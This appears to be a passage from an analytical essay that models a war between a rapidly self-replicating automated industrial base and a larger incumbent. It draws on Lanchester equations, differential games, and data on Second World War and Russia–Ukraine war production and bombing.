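The new model predicts each army's size from that army's own record, so its better scores don't support the idea that a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers. Liang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model needs data from only one side. In its simplest form, it assumes that a force shrinks by the same proportion tomorrow as it did today. That may work well over a single day, but it can't predict who would win a war between two growing bases.

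MacKay expects the equations to fit poorly, because they assume constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and an army in that situation is unlikely to keep accurate daily records. Good records tend to come from battles that were a series of small engagements. He may be right, but then the equations are hardest to check in the battles where they should work best.

The most worrying result for the thresholds is that a numerical advantage may matter less than either the square law or the linear law assumes. Bracken proposed a general version of these laws in which each side's losses depend on adjustable powers of both forces, and MacKay reports that the best-fitting powers vary enormously between battles. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggested that a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers to the power 0.45 and its own to the power 0.75. Suppose one side is ten times as large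 as the other and the units are equally effective. Under the square law, the smaller side loses 100 times as large a share of its force per day as the larger side. The ratio is 10 under the linear law and only 5 with Hartley's powers.

On that evidence, the square law probably exaggerates the danger to a small challenger, and the low thresholds under crowding or unaimed fire deserve as much weight as the higher ones. But the evidence is about soldiers and tanks in battles lasting days or weeks, and none of the tests measured how quickly one industrial economy can destroy another.

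### Chance and unknown attrition rates

The equations also omit chance. In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Liang and Zhong (2025) add random variation to the square law and calculate the probability that an attacker wins. They use this model to examine the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Whether the rule holds depends on how effective each side's units are and how many losses each side will tolerate.

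In a war between growing bases, luck matters most when the ratio is near the threshold, because under the equation for the ratio, any small departure from it grows. With doubling times of one and two years, a departure doubles in about 23 months at *k* = 0.05 and in 25 days at *k* = 5. In a fast war between well-matched sides, good luck in the first month could matter more than any difference in how quickly they build.

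Willingness to accept losses could also change the outcome. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay note that an army usually surrenders or withdraws once its losses pass some limit, before it has nothing left. An incumbent that stopped fighting after destroying 90% of a challenger's base would set the challenger back 3.3 doublings. If the remaining base could still make everything it needed and doubled every year, it would recover in a little over three years.

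The largest uncertainty is the attrition rate, meaning how many units of industry one unit of an automated economy could destroy in a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of it. Increasing the rate from 0.05 to 5 a year raises the threshold from 14% to 97%, a bigger change than almost any plausible error in the two economies' doubling times would cause. The thresholds are useful for showing what a small challenger would need, but they can't predict who would win a particular war.

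A fixed attrition rate also poorly describes a war that opens with one very large strike. A base that doubles every year grows by only 0.2% in a day. If the incumbent could destroy most of the challenger's base in a day, for example with nuclear weapons, the challenger's doubling time would have almost no effect until the survivors began to rebuild.

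## When should a growing base build factories and when weapons?

If the date of a war is known in advance, a base gets the largest arsenal by building only factories until 1.44 doubling times before the war, and only weapons after that. A base that doubles every year would start building weapons about 17 months before the war and would have none until then. The models in earlier sections leave out this choice, because in them a unit of industry can grow and fight at the same time.

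### The best plan for a known date

Let F be the stock of factories, including the mines and power plants behind them, and W the stock of weapons. If the base spends a share *u* of its output on weapons, then

dF/dt = (1 − u) × gF

dW/dt = u × pF

where *p* is the number of weapons that one unit of factories can make in a year. Suppose the war comes at time T, and the base builds only factories until *s* years before it and only weapons from then on. Its arsenal when the war starts is

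W(T) = p × s × F₀ × e^(g(T − s))

A larger *s* gives the factories more time to make weapons but leaves fewer factories to make them. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives s = 1/g, which is 1.44 doubling times.

The best plan switches all output from factories to weapons at once, because the comparison between the two is the same for every unit of output at a given moment. The output that builds one unit of factories could make p/g weapons instead. A unit of factories finished *s* years before the war can make at least p × s weapons, so building it is better whenever *s* is more than 1/g. The time 1/g is the payback time from the earlier discussion of growth rates, which is how long a base takes to produce its own value.

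The same pattern appears in an economic model by Lancaster, which *A Very Short Tour on Differential Games* (Calogero, 2020) works through. Capitalists who want to consume as much as possible before a fixed date invest everything they control until a certain moment, then stop investing entirely.

The best time to switch from building factories to building weapons doesn't depend on the base's size or on how good its factories are at making weapons, but it does depend on retooling. If the factories stood idle for six months during retooling, the base would have to stop growing 23 months before the war, and its arsenal would be 29% smaller.

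The table shows a base that starts at size 1 and doubles every year, with war expected in five years. It measures weapons by the value of the factories that the same output would have built, so *p* equals *g*.

| Year | Factories | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3.6 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

If the base had put a constant share of its output into weapons, it could have built at most 4.7 units of them, with a share of about 45%. But switching fully to weapons leaves the base with fewer factories than the 32 units it would otherwise have had in the fifth year.

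### What a surprise attack would find

If the attack came in the fourth year, one year early, the challenger would have 31% of its planned arsenal, and if it came 17 months early, the challenger would have no weapons. Suppose the incumbent started ten times as large as the challenger and doubled every 20 years. The challenger would have as many factories as the incumbent after three and a half years, almost exactly when it made its first weapon, so it would have been unarmed for the whole time it was smaller.

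The danger depends on how much warning the challenger gets. A base that puts all its output into weapons for *w* years builds an arsenal worth g × w times as much as its factories, or 17% of their value with three months' warning. Suppose the incumbent keeps a standing arsenal worth 0.5 units, or 5% of its starting industry, and doesn't add to it. The challenger would need almost nine months to match that arsenal if it switched to weapons at the start of the race, about four months if it switched after one year, and 33 days if it switched after three. A base that doubled every month could wait until 44 days before the war to switch.

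In these figures, the factories add no fighting strength. Some trucks, drones and robots could fight with little modification, so a real base would not be completely defenceless.

### When nobody knows the date

Suppose instead that an attack could come at any time, with a constant risk of *h* per year. If *h* is less than *g*, a base trying to maximise the average size of its arsenal when the attack comes would never make a weapon, because the average is dominated by the few cases in which peace lasts for decades and the arsenal could be enormous. This plan is absurd, because a base destroyed in its second year gets no benefit from those cases.

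A more sensible goal counts each doubling of the arsenal as equally valuable, which means maximising the average of its logarithm. Let K be the total value of factories and weapons together. If the base keeps a fixed share *u* of this total in weapons, it also spends a share *u* of its output on them, and K grows at the rate (1 − u) × g. The average wait for an attack is 1/h years, so the expected logarithm of the arsenal is

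ln K₀ + ln u + (1 − u) × g/h

This is largest when

u = h/g

The base's growth rate is then g − h, so each percentage point of yearly risk lowers it by one percentage point. The table applies this to a base that would double every year without this risk and starts at a tenth the size of an incumbent that doubles every 20 years.

| Risk *h*, per year | Share of output spent on weapons | Doubling time | Catch-up time | Chance of attack before then |
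|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 months | 3.5 years | 0% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 13 months | 3.8 years | 17% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 14 months | 4.1 years | 34% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 17 months | 5.0 years | 63% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 24 months | 7.5 years | 93% |

The catch-up times count weapons as part of the base and assume it starts with the right share of them. A moderate risk of attack slows growth surprisingly little. At a risk of 0.1, the base would have about 5.1 units of factories and 0.86 of weapons after three years, versus eight units of factories and no weapons under the plan for a known attack date. At 0.35, half of output goes to weapons, and the attack will probably come first anyway.

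Assuming a constant risk of attack is a simplification, because the incumbent chooses the date and its choice may depend on what the challenger builds. *An Attrition Game*, an operations research paper, models an attacker that picks when to strike and a defender that divides its forces among levels of readiness. The defender does best with a fixed plan, but the attacker should choose its date at random. Delay helps the attacker in that game because the defence wears down over time, whereas in a doubling-time race it helps the challenger. The incumbent would still benefit from being unpredictable, since a challenger that knew the date could put off making weapons until the last 17 months.

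### Building while the fighting goes on

Weapons are worth more if a war is already under way, because a weapon that arrives early destroys enemies before they can do more damage. Several papers study the timing of reinforcements. *Direct and inverse solution of the Lanchester square law* (1994) calculates the size of each force for any schedule of reinforcements, and also infers the attrition rates from the force sizes. *An optimal control problem in determining the optimal reinforcement schedules* (2003) looks for the schedule that brings forces to a required strength at a chosen time. In *Differential Game for a Class of Warfare Dynamic Systems with Reinforcement* (Chen and Qiu, 2014), both sides choose their schedules against each other, and an algorithm finds the best pair.

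A schedule of arrivals leaves open whether the output would have been better spent on factories. The two-stock model can answer that for a simple case. Suppose both sides have the attrition rate *k* and the factories are out of the enemy's reach. Under the equations with constant production, a numerical advantage grows at the rate *k*, so a weapon in place *s* years before the deciding moment is worth e^(ks) weapons at the end. A factory finished at that time would make a stream of weapons worth p × (e^(ks) − 1)/k in total. The output needed to build it could have made p/g weapons at once, worth (p/g) × e^(ks). The two are equal when

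s = −ln(1 − k/g) / k

With a one-year doubling time, the base should switch to weapons 19 months before the deciding moment if *k* is 0.1 a year, 24 months before if it is 0.35, and 40 months before if it is 0.6. If *k* is as high as *g*, about 0.69, the base should build only weapons from the first day of the war.

### Isaacs's war of attrition and attack

Each side must also decide what to shoot at. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied this choice in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. A differential game is a contest in which each player keeps adjusting a decision that affects how the situation changes over time.

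In the version Calogero presents, two countries, A and B, have stocks of war resources x₁ and x₂. They produce new resources at constant rates m₁ and m₂. A uses a share α of its forces to destroy B's supply and the rest for direct attack, while B divides its forces in the same way with a share β:

dx₁/dt = m₁ − c₁βx₂

dx₂/dt = m₂ − c₂αx₁

Here c₁ measures how effective B's weapons are against A's supply, and c₂ how effective A's are against B's. A tries to maximise its total advantage in direct attack over the whole war,

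∫ [(1 − α)x₁ − (1 − β)x₂] dt

from the start to a fixed end date, and B tries to minimise it.

If A's weapons are the more effective against supply, so that c₂ is larger than c₁, a long war has three stages. At first both countries attack only supply. B then turns to direct attack at

(1/c₂) × √((2c₂ − c₁)/c₁)

years before the end, and A follows at 1/c₂ years before the end. With c₂ at 1 a year and c₁ at 0.5, B switches about 21 months before the end and A 12 months before.

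A's switching time comes from a comparison like the one between factories and weapons. Forces that attack supply give up direct attack during that time, but the resources they destroy would have taken part in B's attacks until the end. With *s* years left, attacking supply is worthwhile if c₂ × s is more than 1. The same comparison for B would give two years. B continues attacking supply for three months longer because A is still attacking B's supply during that time, so destroying A's resources also protects B's own.

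In Isaacs's game, production never grows, and direct attack adds to a country's score without destroying any of the enemy's forces. Calogero also drops the requirement that stocks stay above zero. Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki (2024), in *On Isaac's War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach*, keep that requirement and find that Isaacs covered only the case where both sides have plenty of forces. With smaller forces, one side can run out before the planned switch. Their proof that the strategies are optimal covers only the last two stages. They conclude that the country with better weapons would probably win, but that enough extra production on the other side could reverse that.

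Exponential growth makes early attacks on supply much more valuable. In the two-stock model, destroying a unit of factories *s* years before a decisive battle leaves its owner with e^(gs − 1) fewer units of weapons at the battle if *s* is at least 1/g, and g × s fewer if *s* is less than 1/g.

| Time before the battle | Weapons lost for each unit of factories destroyed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 11.8 |
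| 3 years | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 1.5 |
| 17 months | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 0.35 |

If an attacker can destroy factories and weapons of equal value with the same effort, it should hit factories until 1.44 doubling times before the battle, and weapons after that. If the opposing base knows the date of the battle and follows the best plan, it would have no weapons before that point, so the attacker would have little choice but to hit factories.

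### Supply units in Lanchester models

Other models include supply directly in the Lanchester equations. *Some properties of nonlinear Lanchester equations with an application in military* (2017) assumes that damage to a support network makes the forces that rely on it less effective. It solves a restricted case mathematically and handles more complex cases with reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves by trial and error.

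Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units*, extend this to one attacker facing several armies, each with its own supply unit. An army's attrition rate falls in a straight line from α_c when its supply unit is intact to α_d when the unit is gone. Nguyen and colleagues give every target a "threatening rate", and the attacker should concentrate all its fire on the target with the highest rate:

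- for an army, α_c × r_R
- for its supply unit, r_A × (α_c − α_d) × R₀/A₀

Here r_R and r_A are the rates at which the attacker destroys the army and the supply unit, and R₀ and A₀ are their starting sizes. A target's threatening rate measures how quickly firing at it reduces the damage the attacker suffers. The supply unit is a good target if it is small, easy to destroy and important to a large army.

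Their third numerical example shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. The attacker has 400 units. The first army has 120 units, with 50 in its supply unit, and the second has 150, with 40 in its supply unit. Solving their equations with their own parameters gives these results:

| Order of targets | Attacker's survivors |
|---|---|
| Second army, first supply unit, first army | 135 |
| Second supply unit, first supply unit, second army, first army | 125 |
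| Second army, first army | 115 |
| Second supply unit, second army, first supply unit, first army | 44 |
| Second supply unit, first supply unit, first army, second army | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend the last order. After the attacker destroys the first supply unit, the first army's threatening rate falls from 0.16 to 0.08, below the second army's 0.15. They appear to have kept using 0.16, so they send the attacker against the wrong army and the attacker loses the battle. Applying their rule correctly gives the second row of the table, which still isn't the best plan. The rule reduces damage as fast as possible at each moment, so it doesn't account for the fact that destroying an army makes its supply unit irrelevant.

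In this model, supply makes existing soldiers more dangerous but doesn't produce new ones, so destroying it has only a one-off effect, unlike destroying factories that build more factories.

### What happens when information is poor

Calogero writes that both players in a differential game need to know how the situation evolves, what each side can do and wants, the time, and the starting position. In a real race, the incumbent might not know how many factories the challenger has, and neither side would know the attrition rates. In Isaacs's game, both sides also need to know when the war will end, because they count their switching times back from that date. Benghebrid and colleagues prefer strategies that respond to the current size of both forces. Such strategies can correct for surprises, but only if each side can see the other's forces.

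The answer can depend on the goal. Taylor and Brown examined four ways of scoring the same infantry attack and found that the best use of supporting fire depended on the scoring. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* reaches a similar result for an army choosing how to divide its forces among separate battles. An army that wants to destroy as many enemies as possible may do best to commit everything to a battle it can't win, even when it could win a smaller one.

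The same paper shows that an army trying to maximise enemy losses should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly the number of units needed to win, with at most one exception. Under the square law, a force that is 5% too small loses all its units and leaves 31% of the enemy alive. An incumbent that used this plan against several industrial sites and underestimated their defences would lose the forces it sent, and the surviving sites could keep growing.

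Misjudging the date of a war does less damage if the base arms too early than if it arms too late. With a one-year doubling time, a base that switches to weapons a year too early builds an arsenal only 15% smaller than the best possible. If it switches a year too late, the arsenal is 39% smaller, and if it switches on schedule but the enemy attacks a year sooner than expected, the arsenal is 69% smaller. A challenger that is unsure of the date should therefore start making weapons well before the switching date given by the formula.

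## What do past wars show about industry that grows under attack?

Countries at war have doubled their output of particular weapons in as little as six months, though 12 to 20 months was more common. The doublings stopped after a few years, and the countries' economies as a whole grew much more slowly. In the Second World War, Allied bombing of German factories delayed the growth of arms output by months, but attacks on oil plants and railways made the war economy collapse.

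### How fast arms output doubled

If output rises from A to B over *t* months, the average doubling time in months is

d = t / log₂(B/A)

American factories made about 12,800 aircraft in 1940 and 85,900 in 1943. That is a 6.7-fold rise, or 2.75 doublings in 36 months, so output doubled every 13 months. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Output | At the start | At the end | Doubling time |
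|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, 1940–43 | 12,800 a year | 85,900 a year | 13 months |
| American aircraft, 1943–44 | 85,900 a year | 96,300 a year | 6 years |
| German aircraft, 1939–42 | 8,295 a year | 15,596 a year | 3.3 years |
| German aircraft, 1942–44 | 15,596 a year | 39,807 a year | 18 months |
| German arms index, February 1942 to July 1944 | 100 | 330 | 17 months |
| Soviet tanks, 1941–42 | 6,600 a year | 24,400 a year | 6 months |
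| Soviet tanks, 1942–44 | 24,400 a year | 29,000 a year | 8 years |
| Russian tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, late 2022 to mid-2024 | 753 a quarter | 1,908 a quarter | 13 months |

The German aircraft counts come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official team that inspected German plants and records and interrogated surviving leaders. The arms index, which starts when Albert Speer became armaments minister, comes from *The Wages of Destruction* (Tooze, 2006), a history of the Nazi economy.

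The German figures probably exaggerate how fast industry could grow. Hitler had ordered large cuts in war production in September 1941, when he thought he had beaten the Soviet Union, so Speer started from a low level. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) revises the output series and finds continuous expansion with no break in 1942. It attributes the apparent miracle to manipulation by Speer and his statisticians. Tooze reports that Speer added a week of expected August output to the totals he announced for July 1944. If the index includes that week, the true July figure was about 270 and the doubling time about 20 months. Sources differ even on simple counts, with the Survey giving 3,375 fighters for September 1944 and Tooze almost 2,900.

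### Converted plants and new ones

Wartime output can rise quickly because a country can convert factories that were making something else. General Motors turned five car plants over to naval aircraft in January 1942. About eight months later it flew its first fighter, built with parts from Grumman, the plane's designer. Ford began building a new plant on bare ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. It finished its first bombers there about 17 months later and didn't reach one an hour until 1944.

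New plants nevertheless accounted for much of the growth. The floor space of American aircraft factories grew more than tenfold between the start of 1940 and the end of 1943, doubling in less than 15 months. But aircraft makers got their steel, cement and machine tools from the rest of the economy, much as a small group of automated factories could be supplied by outside investors. By official figures, the American economy as a whole grew by about three-quarters from 1940 to 1944, a doubling time of about five years, and part of that growth came from hiring the unemployed. A self-replicating base has to double everything it uses, so five years is a fairer comparison than the aircraft industry's doubling time.

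National accounts in *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025), a study of economic warfare between Britain and Germany, show how much of Germany's war effort was conversion. At constant prices, German government spending rose from 45 billion Reichsmarks in 1939 to 109 billion in 1943, a doubling time of about three years. The table breaks down the extra 64 billion by source.

| Source of the extra government spending, 1939–43 | Billions of Reichsmarks |
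|---|---|
| Higher domestic output | 21 |
| More net imports, largely from occupied countries | 20 |
| Lower consumption | 14 |
| Lower investment | 9 |

Domestic output grew by only 16% over those four years, which would double it in about 18 years. Harrison and Voth warn that these figures are rough and understate investment, but their figures for factories and equipment also show slow growth. In the territory that became West Germany, the gross value of industrial plant was 20% higher in 1945 than in 1936, after bombing had destroyed about a sixth of it. At that rate, it would double in 34 years. A rough calculation puts the doubling time without the destruction at about 17 years.

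Germany's fastest growth came in 1944, when aircraft output by weight doubled in the five months after February. Speer's officials credited their own reorganisation. Tooze gives more weight to labour and materials, and notes that even a simple fighter took six months to make, so decisions taken in 1943 must explain much of the rise. The Air Ministry had obtained 560,000 more workers that year. Many were forced labourers, including about 100,000 concentration camp prisoners supplied in 1943 and 1944. At least 20,000 people died in the Flossenbürg camp system, which made fighter parts. Aircraft plants also worked a 72-hour week and took over capacity from tank makers, which, like the added labour, is unlike growth from factories building more factories.

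### What bombing did to German arms output

The Survey concluded that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production. Most plants stood on the edges of cities, and output recovered within weeks. A British team reached a similar conclusion by comparing 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that bombers had largely spared. Between April 1943 and June 1944, output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others in total output and only 6% short in war production. German officials were shifting the losses onto civilian goods.

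Attacks on single industries also disappointed the Allies. In August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, where plants made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Output there fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. But the Americans lost 36 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid in October, so they stayed away for four months. Germany used up its stocks, redesigned equipment to take other bearings and spread production over more sites. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production. It also found that machine tools usually survived raids that wrecked the buildings around them. After a week of heavy attacks on aircraft plants in February 1944, Germany accepted more aircraft in March than in January.

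Tooze thinks such findings miss the growth that bombing prevented. According to *The Wages of Destruction*, German arms output had no sustained growth between July 1943 and February 1944. In Rees and Tooze's interview on the worst mistake of the war, he attributes this to British attacks on the Ruhr, the coal and steel region at the start of nearly every German supply chain. Steel output became unpredictable, and arms output levelled off just as Germany's enemies were accelerating. He says the British then wasted their advantage by bombing Berlin instead, a huge and distant city at the far end of the chain.

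The seven-month pause in growth may have put Germany about five months behind. This rough estimate assumes that the index had already reached about 230 by July 1943, which means it had been doubling every 14 months. Seven more months at that pace would have added half a doubling and brought it to about 325 in February 1944. It actually reached that level in July.

The British team estimated a much smaller loss. It worked out what every plant could have produced and found an average shortfall of 16 index points, or 6 to 7% of output, from April 1943 to June 1944. This method understates the loss because it leaves out plants that Germany failed to build because of the raids. Projecting the earlier growth forward probably overstates it, since Germany was running out of idle machines and the early growth could not have lasted. The true loss by early 1944 may well lie between 7% and 30%.

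The steel figures are also uncertain. HistoryNet, summarising Tooze, gives a shortfall of 400,000 tons a month, whereas the Survey found that Ruhr output fell by about a tenth, or roughly 130,000 tons. The larger figure may be measured against what planners expected.

Germany also used resources to defend and move its factories. More than half of the aircraft it built after 1941 were fighters. Harrison and Voth report that relocating 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944 took more than 70% of Germany's available construction materials. By German estimates, dispersal reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. The scattered plants also depended more on the railways.

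### Oil, railways and power

Attacks on fuel and transport did far more damage than attacks on final assembly. The table gives the Survey's figures for the period after the main campaigns began.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic oil plants | 316,000 tons a month, spring 1944 | 17,000 tons, September 1944 |
| Aviation petrol from those plants | 175,000 tons, April 1944 | 5,000 tons, September 1944 |
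| Railway wagons loaded | 900,000 a week, August 1944 | 214,000 a week, early March 1945 |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles | 1,616 in August 1944 | 1,854 in December 1944 |

Germany's oil plants were large connected complexes that engineers could not easily divide among small sites. Leuna, the largest, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack in May 1944. But the Allies attacked it 22 times, and its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack onward. The attacks also hurt other industries, because the same plants supplied nitrogen for explosives and hydrogen for synthetic rubber. By the end of 1944, Germany was adding rock salt to the explosive in its shells to make supplies last. It still built thousands of fighters, but lacked the fuel to train pilots.

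The evidence about railways is unusually good because some districts escaped attack. The British team compared 31 districts and found that the 23 under heavy attack accounted for the whole fall in traffic in 1944. Arms output fell one or two months later. According to Harrison and Voth, the average shortfall in war production grew from 16 index points to 123 after June 1944, more than a third of July's record output.

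The bombing also grew heavier as the targets changed. Allied bombing of economic targets averaged 81,000 tons a quarter from April 1943 to June 1944 and 285,000 afterwards. Leuna alone received 18,300 tons, five times as much as all of Germany's aircraft plants received during Big Week in February 1944. The same weight of bombs might have stopped the aircraft factories too. Allied armies were also closing in. Attacks on oil and rail still had an advantage, because almost every factory needed both and Germany could not make up the losses from stock for long.

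Electricity might have been an even better target. The Allies left power stations mostly alone because they thought the German grid could reroute supplies, but the Survey found that they were wrong. Destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40% of generating capacity, and repairs would have been slow. The Survey judged that this would have seriously damaged war production, but nobody tried it. This vulnerability is serious for a fast-growing automated base because electricity is also among the slowest parts of the economy to expand.

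### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

The Soviet Union moved its industry out of Germany's reach. Between July and November 1941, workers dismantled more than 1,500 large plants, loaded the machinery onto trains and reassembled much of it in the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Volga region. Over those months, the German advance and the move cut industrial output by about half. Aircraft production fell from more than 2,000 in September to about 600 in November, undoing nearly two doublings in two months.

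Soviet arms production recovered in well under a year. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet planning, later claimed that by March 1942 the eastern regions alone were making as many arms as the whole country had made at the start of the war. Aircraft output averaged about 2,100 a month in 1942. This took resources from the civilian economy, and national output that year was about a third below its 1940 level.

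The evacuation shows that an industrial base can lose most of its arms output and rebuild it quickly if the machine tools survive. It is weak evidence about rebuilding from nothing, because the railways still worked and the east already had steelworks and mines. The country was also large enough to move factories out of the attacker's reach, which a challenger confined to a small territory could not do.

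### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Ćorić and Smiljanić (2025), in *Economic Sustainment in Attritional Warfare*, compare Russia's production of major land weapons with its losses. Adding up their quarterly figures for 2022 to 2024 gives these totals:

| Weapon | Made | Lost | Made for every 100 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 3,022 | 9,241 | 33 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 9,104 | 17,248 | 53 |
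| Artillery | 792 | 20,746 | 4 |

Ćorić and Smiljanić conclude that Russia's war economy is unsustainable and approaching its "endurance threshold", the total deficit at which it would break down. But they never estimate that threshold, so their model can't give a date. The loss figures are Ukrainian claims, and several of the production figures are approximations. Output of both armoured vehicles and artillery appears to fall by two-thirds in the third quarter of 2024, as it would if the figures covered only one month of that quarter. They then repeat the low numbers for the fourth quarter.

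If Russia really lost 26 guns for each one it made, it could not have kept fighting for three years without enormous stocks. It inherited such stocks from the Soviet Union, and much of its tank "production" has consisted of refurbishing old vehicles. The claimed losses may also be too high. Either way, a large inherited arsenal can cover a shortfall in production for years, and a new challenger would not have one.

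Shell production has grown faster. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated in early 2026 that Russia made about seven million artillery, mortar and rocket rounds in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021. By that estimate, output doubled about every 12 months for four years, even though Ukraine repeatedly struck Russian explosives plants and refineries during that time. Estonia has a stake in the war, which may affect its estimate. Russia also sought ammunition from abroad, and Ćorić and Smiljanić cite an estimate that North Korea has sent it 4.2 to 5.8 million shells and rockets since mid-2023.

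Ukraine has expanded drone production at a similar or faster pace while Russia was bombing its power grid. By official counts, output rose from under a million drones in 2023 to about two million in 2024. Strikes in the spring of 2024 removed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak winter demand. But small workshops can assemble drones with generators and imported parts, many of them Chinese, so Ukraine's experience is weak evidence about an industrial base that must smelt its own metal and make its own motors.

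### Rough numbers for the models

Germany's experience in the Second World War gives two very different values for the attrition rate, which affects the thresholds for a growing challenger more than any other number. One comes from bombing, which destroyed about a sixth of industrial plant in western Germany, mostly in two years, a loss rate of 0.09 a year. In the equations for aimed fire, a base's loss rate is the attrition rate multiplied by the ratio of its enemy's size to its own. The three main Allies together had an economy 4.4 times the size of Germany's in 1941, so the attrition rate comes to about 0.02 a year. At that rate, a challenger that doubles every year could win from about 6% of the size of an incumbent that doubles every two years.

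Railway traffic gives a much higher figure. Wagon loadings halved about every three months from August 1944, which is a loss rate of 2.7 a year and an attrition rate of about 0.6. At that rate, the same challenger would need about 75% of the incumbent's size. The railway figure matters more for a base that has to keep growing, because it reflects whether machines could still get coal and parts, while the lower figure measures only machines destroyed. However, ground fighting and lost territory also contributed to the collapse of the railways.

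Assuming a constant attrition rate also ignores how fast an attack can grow. Allied heavy bombers dropped about 14,600 tons of bombs on occupied Europe in 1940 and 1.19 million in 1944. That tonnage doubled roughly every eight months, while German arms output took twice as long to double.

These cases involve human workforces, and an automated base could fare better or worse under attack. In 1943 the Ruhr lost more steel production to air-raid alerts than to the bombs themselves, and robots would not need to take shelter. But Germany absorbed years of bombing because many factories ran a single shift and civilian consumption could still be cut. An automated base that ran around the clock and reinvested all its output would have no such reserve, so it could repair damage only by diverting machines from growth.

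## Would the incumbent strike in time?

An incumbent would probably have time to strike a base that doubled every year, but it might well decide not to. If the base doubled every month, the race could end before the incumbent had finished preparing an attack. A single successful strike would only delay the challenger unless it left too little industry to regrow.

### What a strike buys

If a strike destroys a fraction *f* of a base, the survivors must double

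log₂(1/(1 − f))

times to get back to where they were.

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay if the base doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 12 months | 1 month |
| 75% | 2.0 | 2 years | 2 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |

Increasing destruction from 90% to 99% adds as much time as destroying the first 90% did, though finding and hitting the last tenth would probably be much harder. The table's figures are for a base whose surviving factories can still make everything they need. A base cut off from trade and left too small to supply itself would not recover on its own, so a strike could end the race without destroying everything.

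An incumbent could also strike repeatedly. To hold a base at the same size with a strike every τ years, each strike has to destroy

f = 1 − 2^(−τ/d)

where *d* is the base's doubling time.

| Time between strikes | Base doubles every year | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 months | 16% | 29% | 88% |
| 1 year | 50% | 75% | 99.98% |

Frequent strikes need to destroy less in total. To keep a base that doubles every year from growing, a yearly strike has to destroy as much industry as the base had at the start of the year. Four quarterly strikes have to destroy only 76% of that amount in total, because the base has less time to grow before each one. But the incumbent would have to keep striking for as long as the challenger kept rebuilding, and the challenger would have learned from the last attack, as Germany did after Schweinfurt.

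### Noticing, deciding and acting

By the catch-up formula, a base at 1% of the incumbent's size needs about seven years to catch up if it doubles every year and the incumbent doubles every 20 years. If the smaller base doubles every month, it needs less than seven months. The incumbent has to notice the build-up, decide what to do and carry out an attack within that time.

A growing industrial base may complete most of its doublings before anyone pays attention. If it started at a millionth of the incumbent's size, it would have completed two-thirds of the doublings it needed to match the incumbent by the time it reached 1%. It would then be hard to overlook, since 1% of American industrial capital is, by Binder's count, $340 billion worth of plant. It would be harder for the incumbent to judge whether the doubling would continue.

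Two attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long the other steps take. The first was on Osirak, a reactor that Iraq agreed to buy from France in the mid-1970s. Israel's cabinet approved the attack in October 1980, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor a little over seven months later, in June 1981. Iraq never rebuilt it but turned to enriching uranium in secret, with more people and money. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack had made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi weapon.

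Stuxnet was a computer worm that made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at damaging speeds. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel and date the start of the operation to 2006, but the clearest damage came in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. If an industrial base that doubled every year lost the same share, it would be set back two months. American officials reportedly estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, while some outside analysts doubted the delay was significant, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

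The table shows how large a base would be when an attack arrived, if the incumbent began to respond when the base reached 1% of the incumbent's size. The incumbent again doubles every 20 years.

| Response time | Base doubles every year | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 7 months, about as long as Osirak took after approval | 1.5% | 2.2% | 125% |
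| 3 years, about as long as Stuxnet took | 7% | 58% | overtaken long before |

Governments can move faster when they think they have to. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Israel waited years over Osirak partly because the reactor was not yet running. A response could therefore take less than seven months, but to respond within weeks, an incumbent would need to draw up attack plans, position forces and agree on what would trigger an attack, all before the build-up began.

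### Why a declining power might attack

Fighting destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on a division that reflected their chances in a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why such an agreement can fail when one state is getting stronger. The rising state can promise to respect today's bargain, but once it is stronger it gains by asking for more, and no higher authority can make it keep that promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion.

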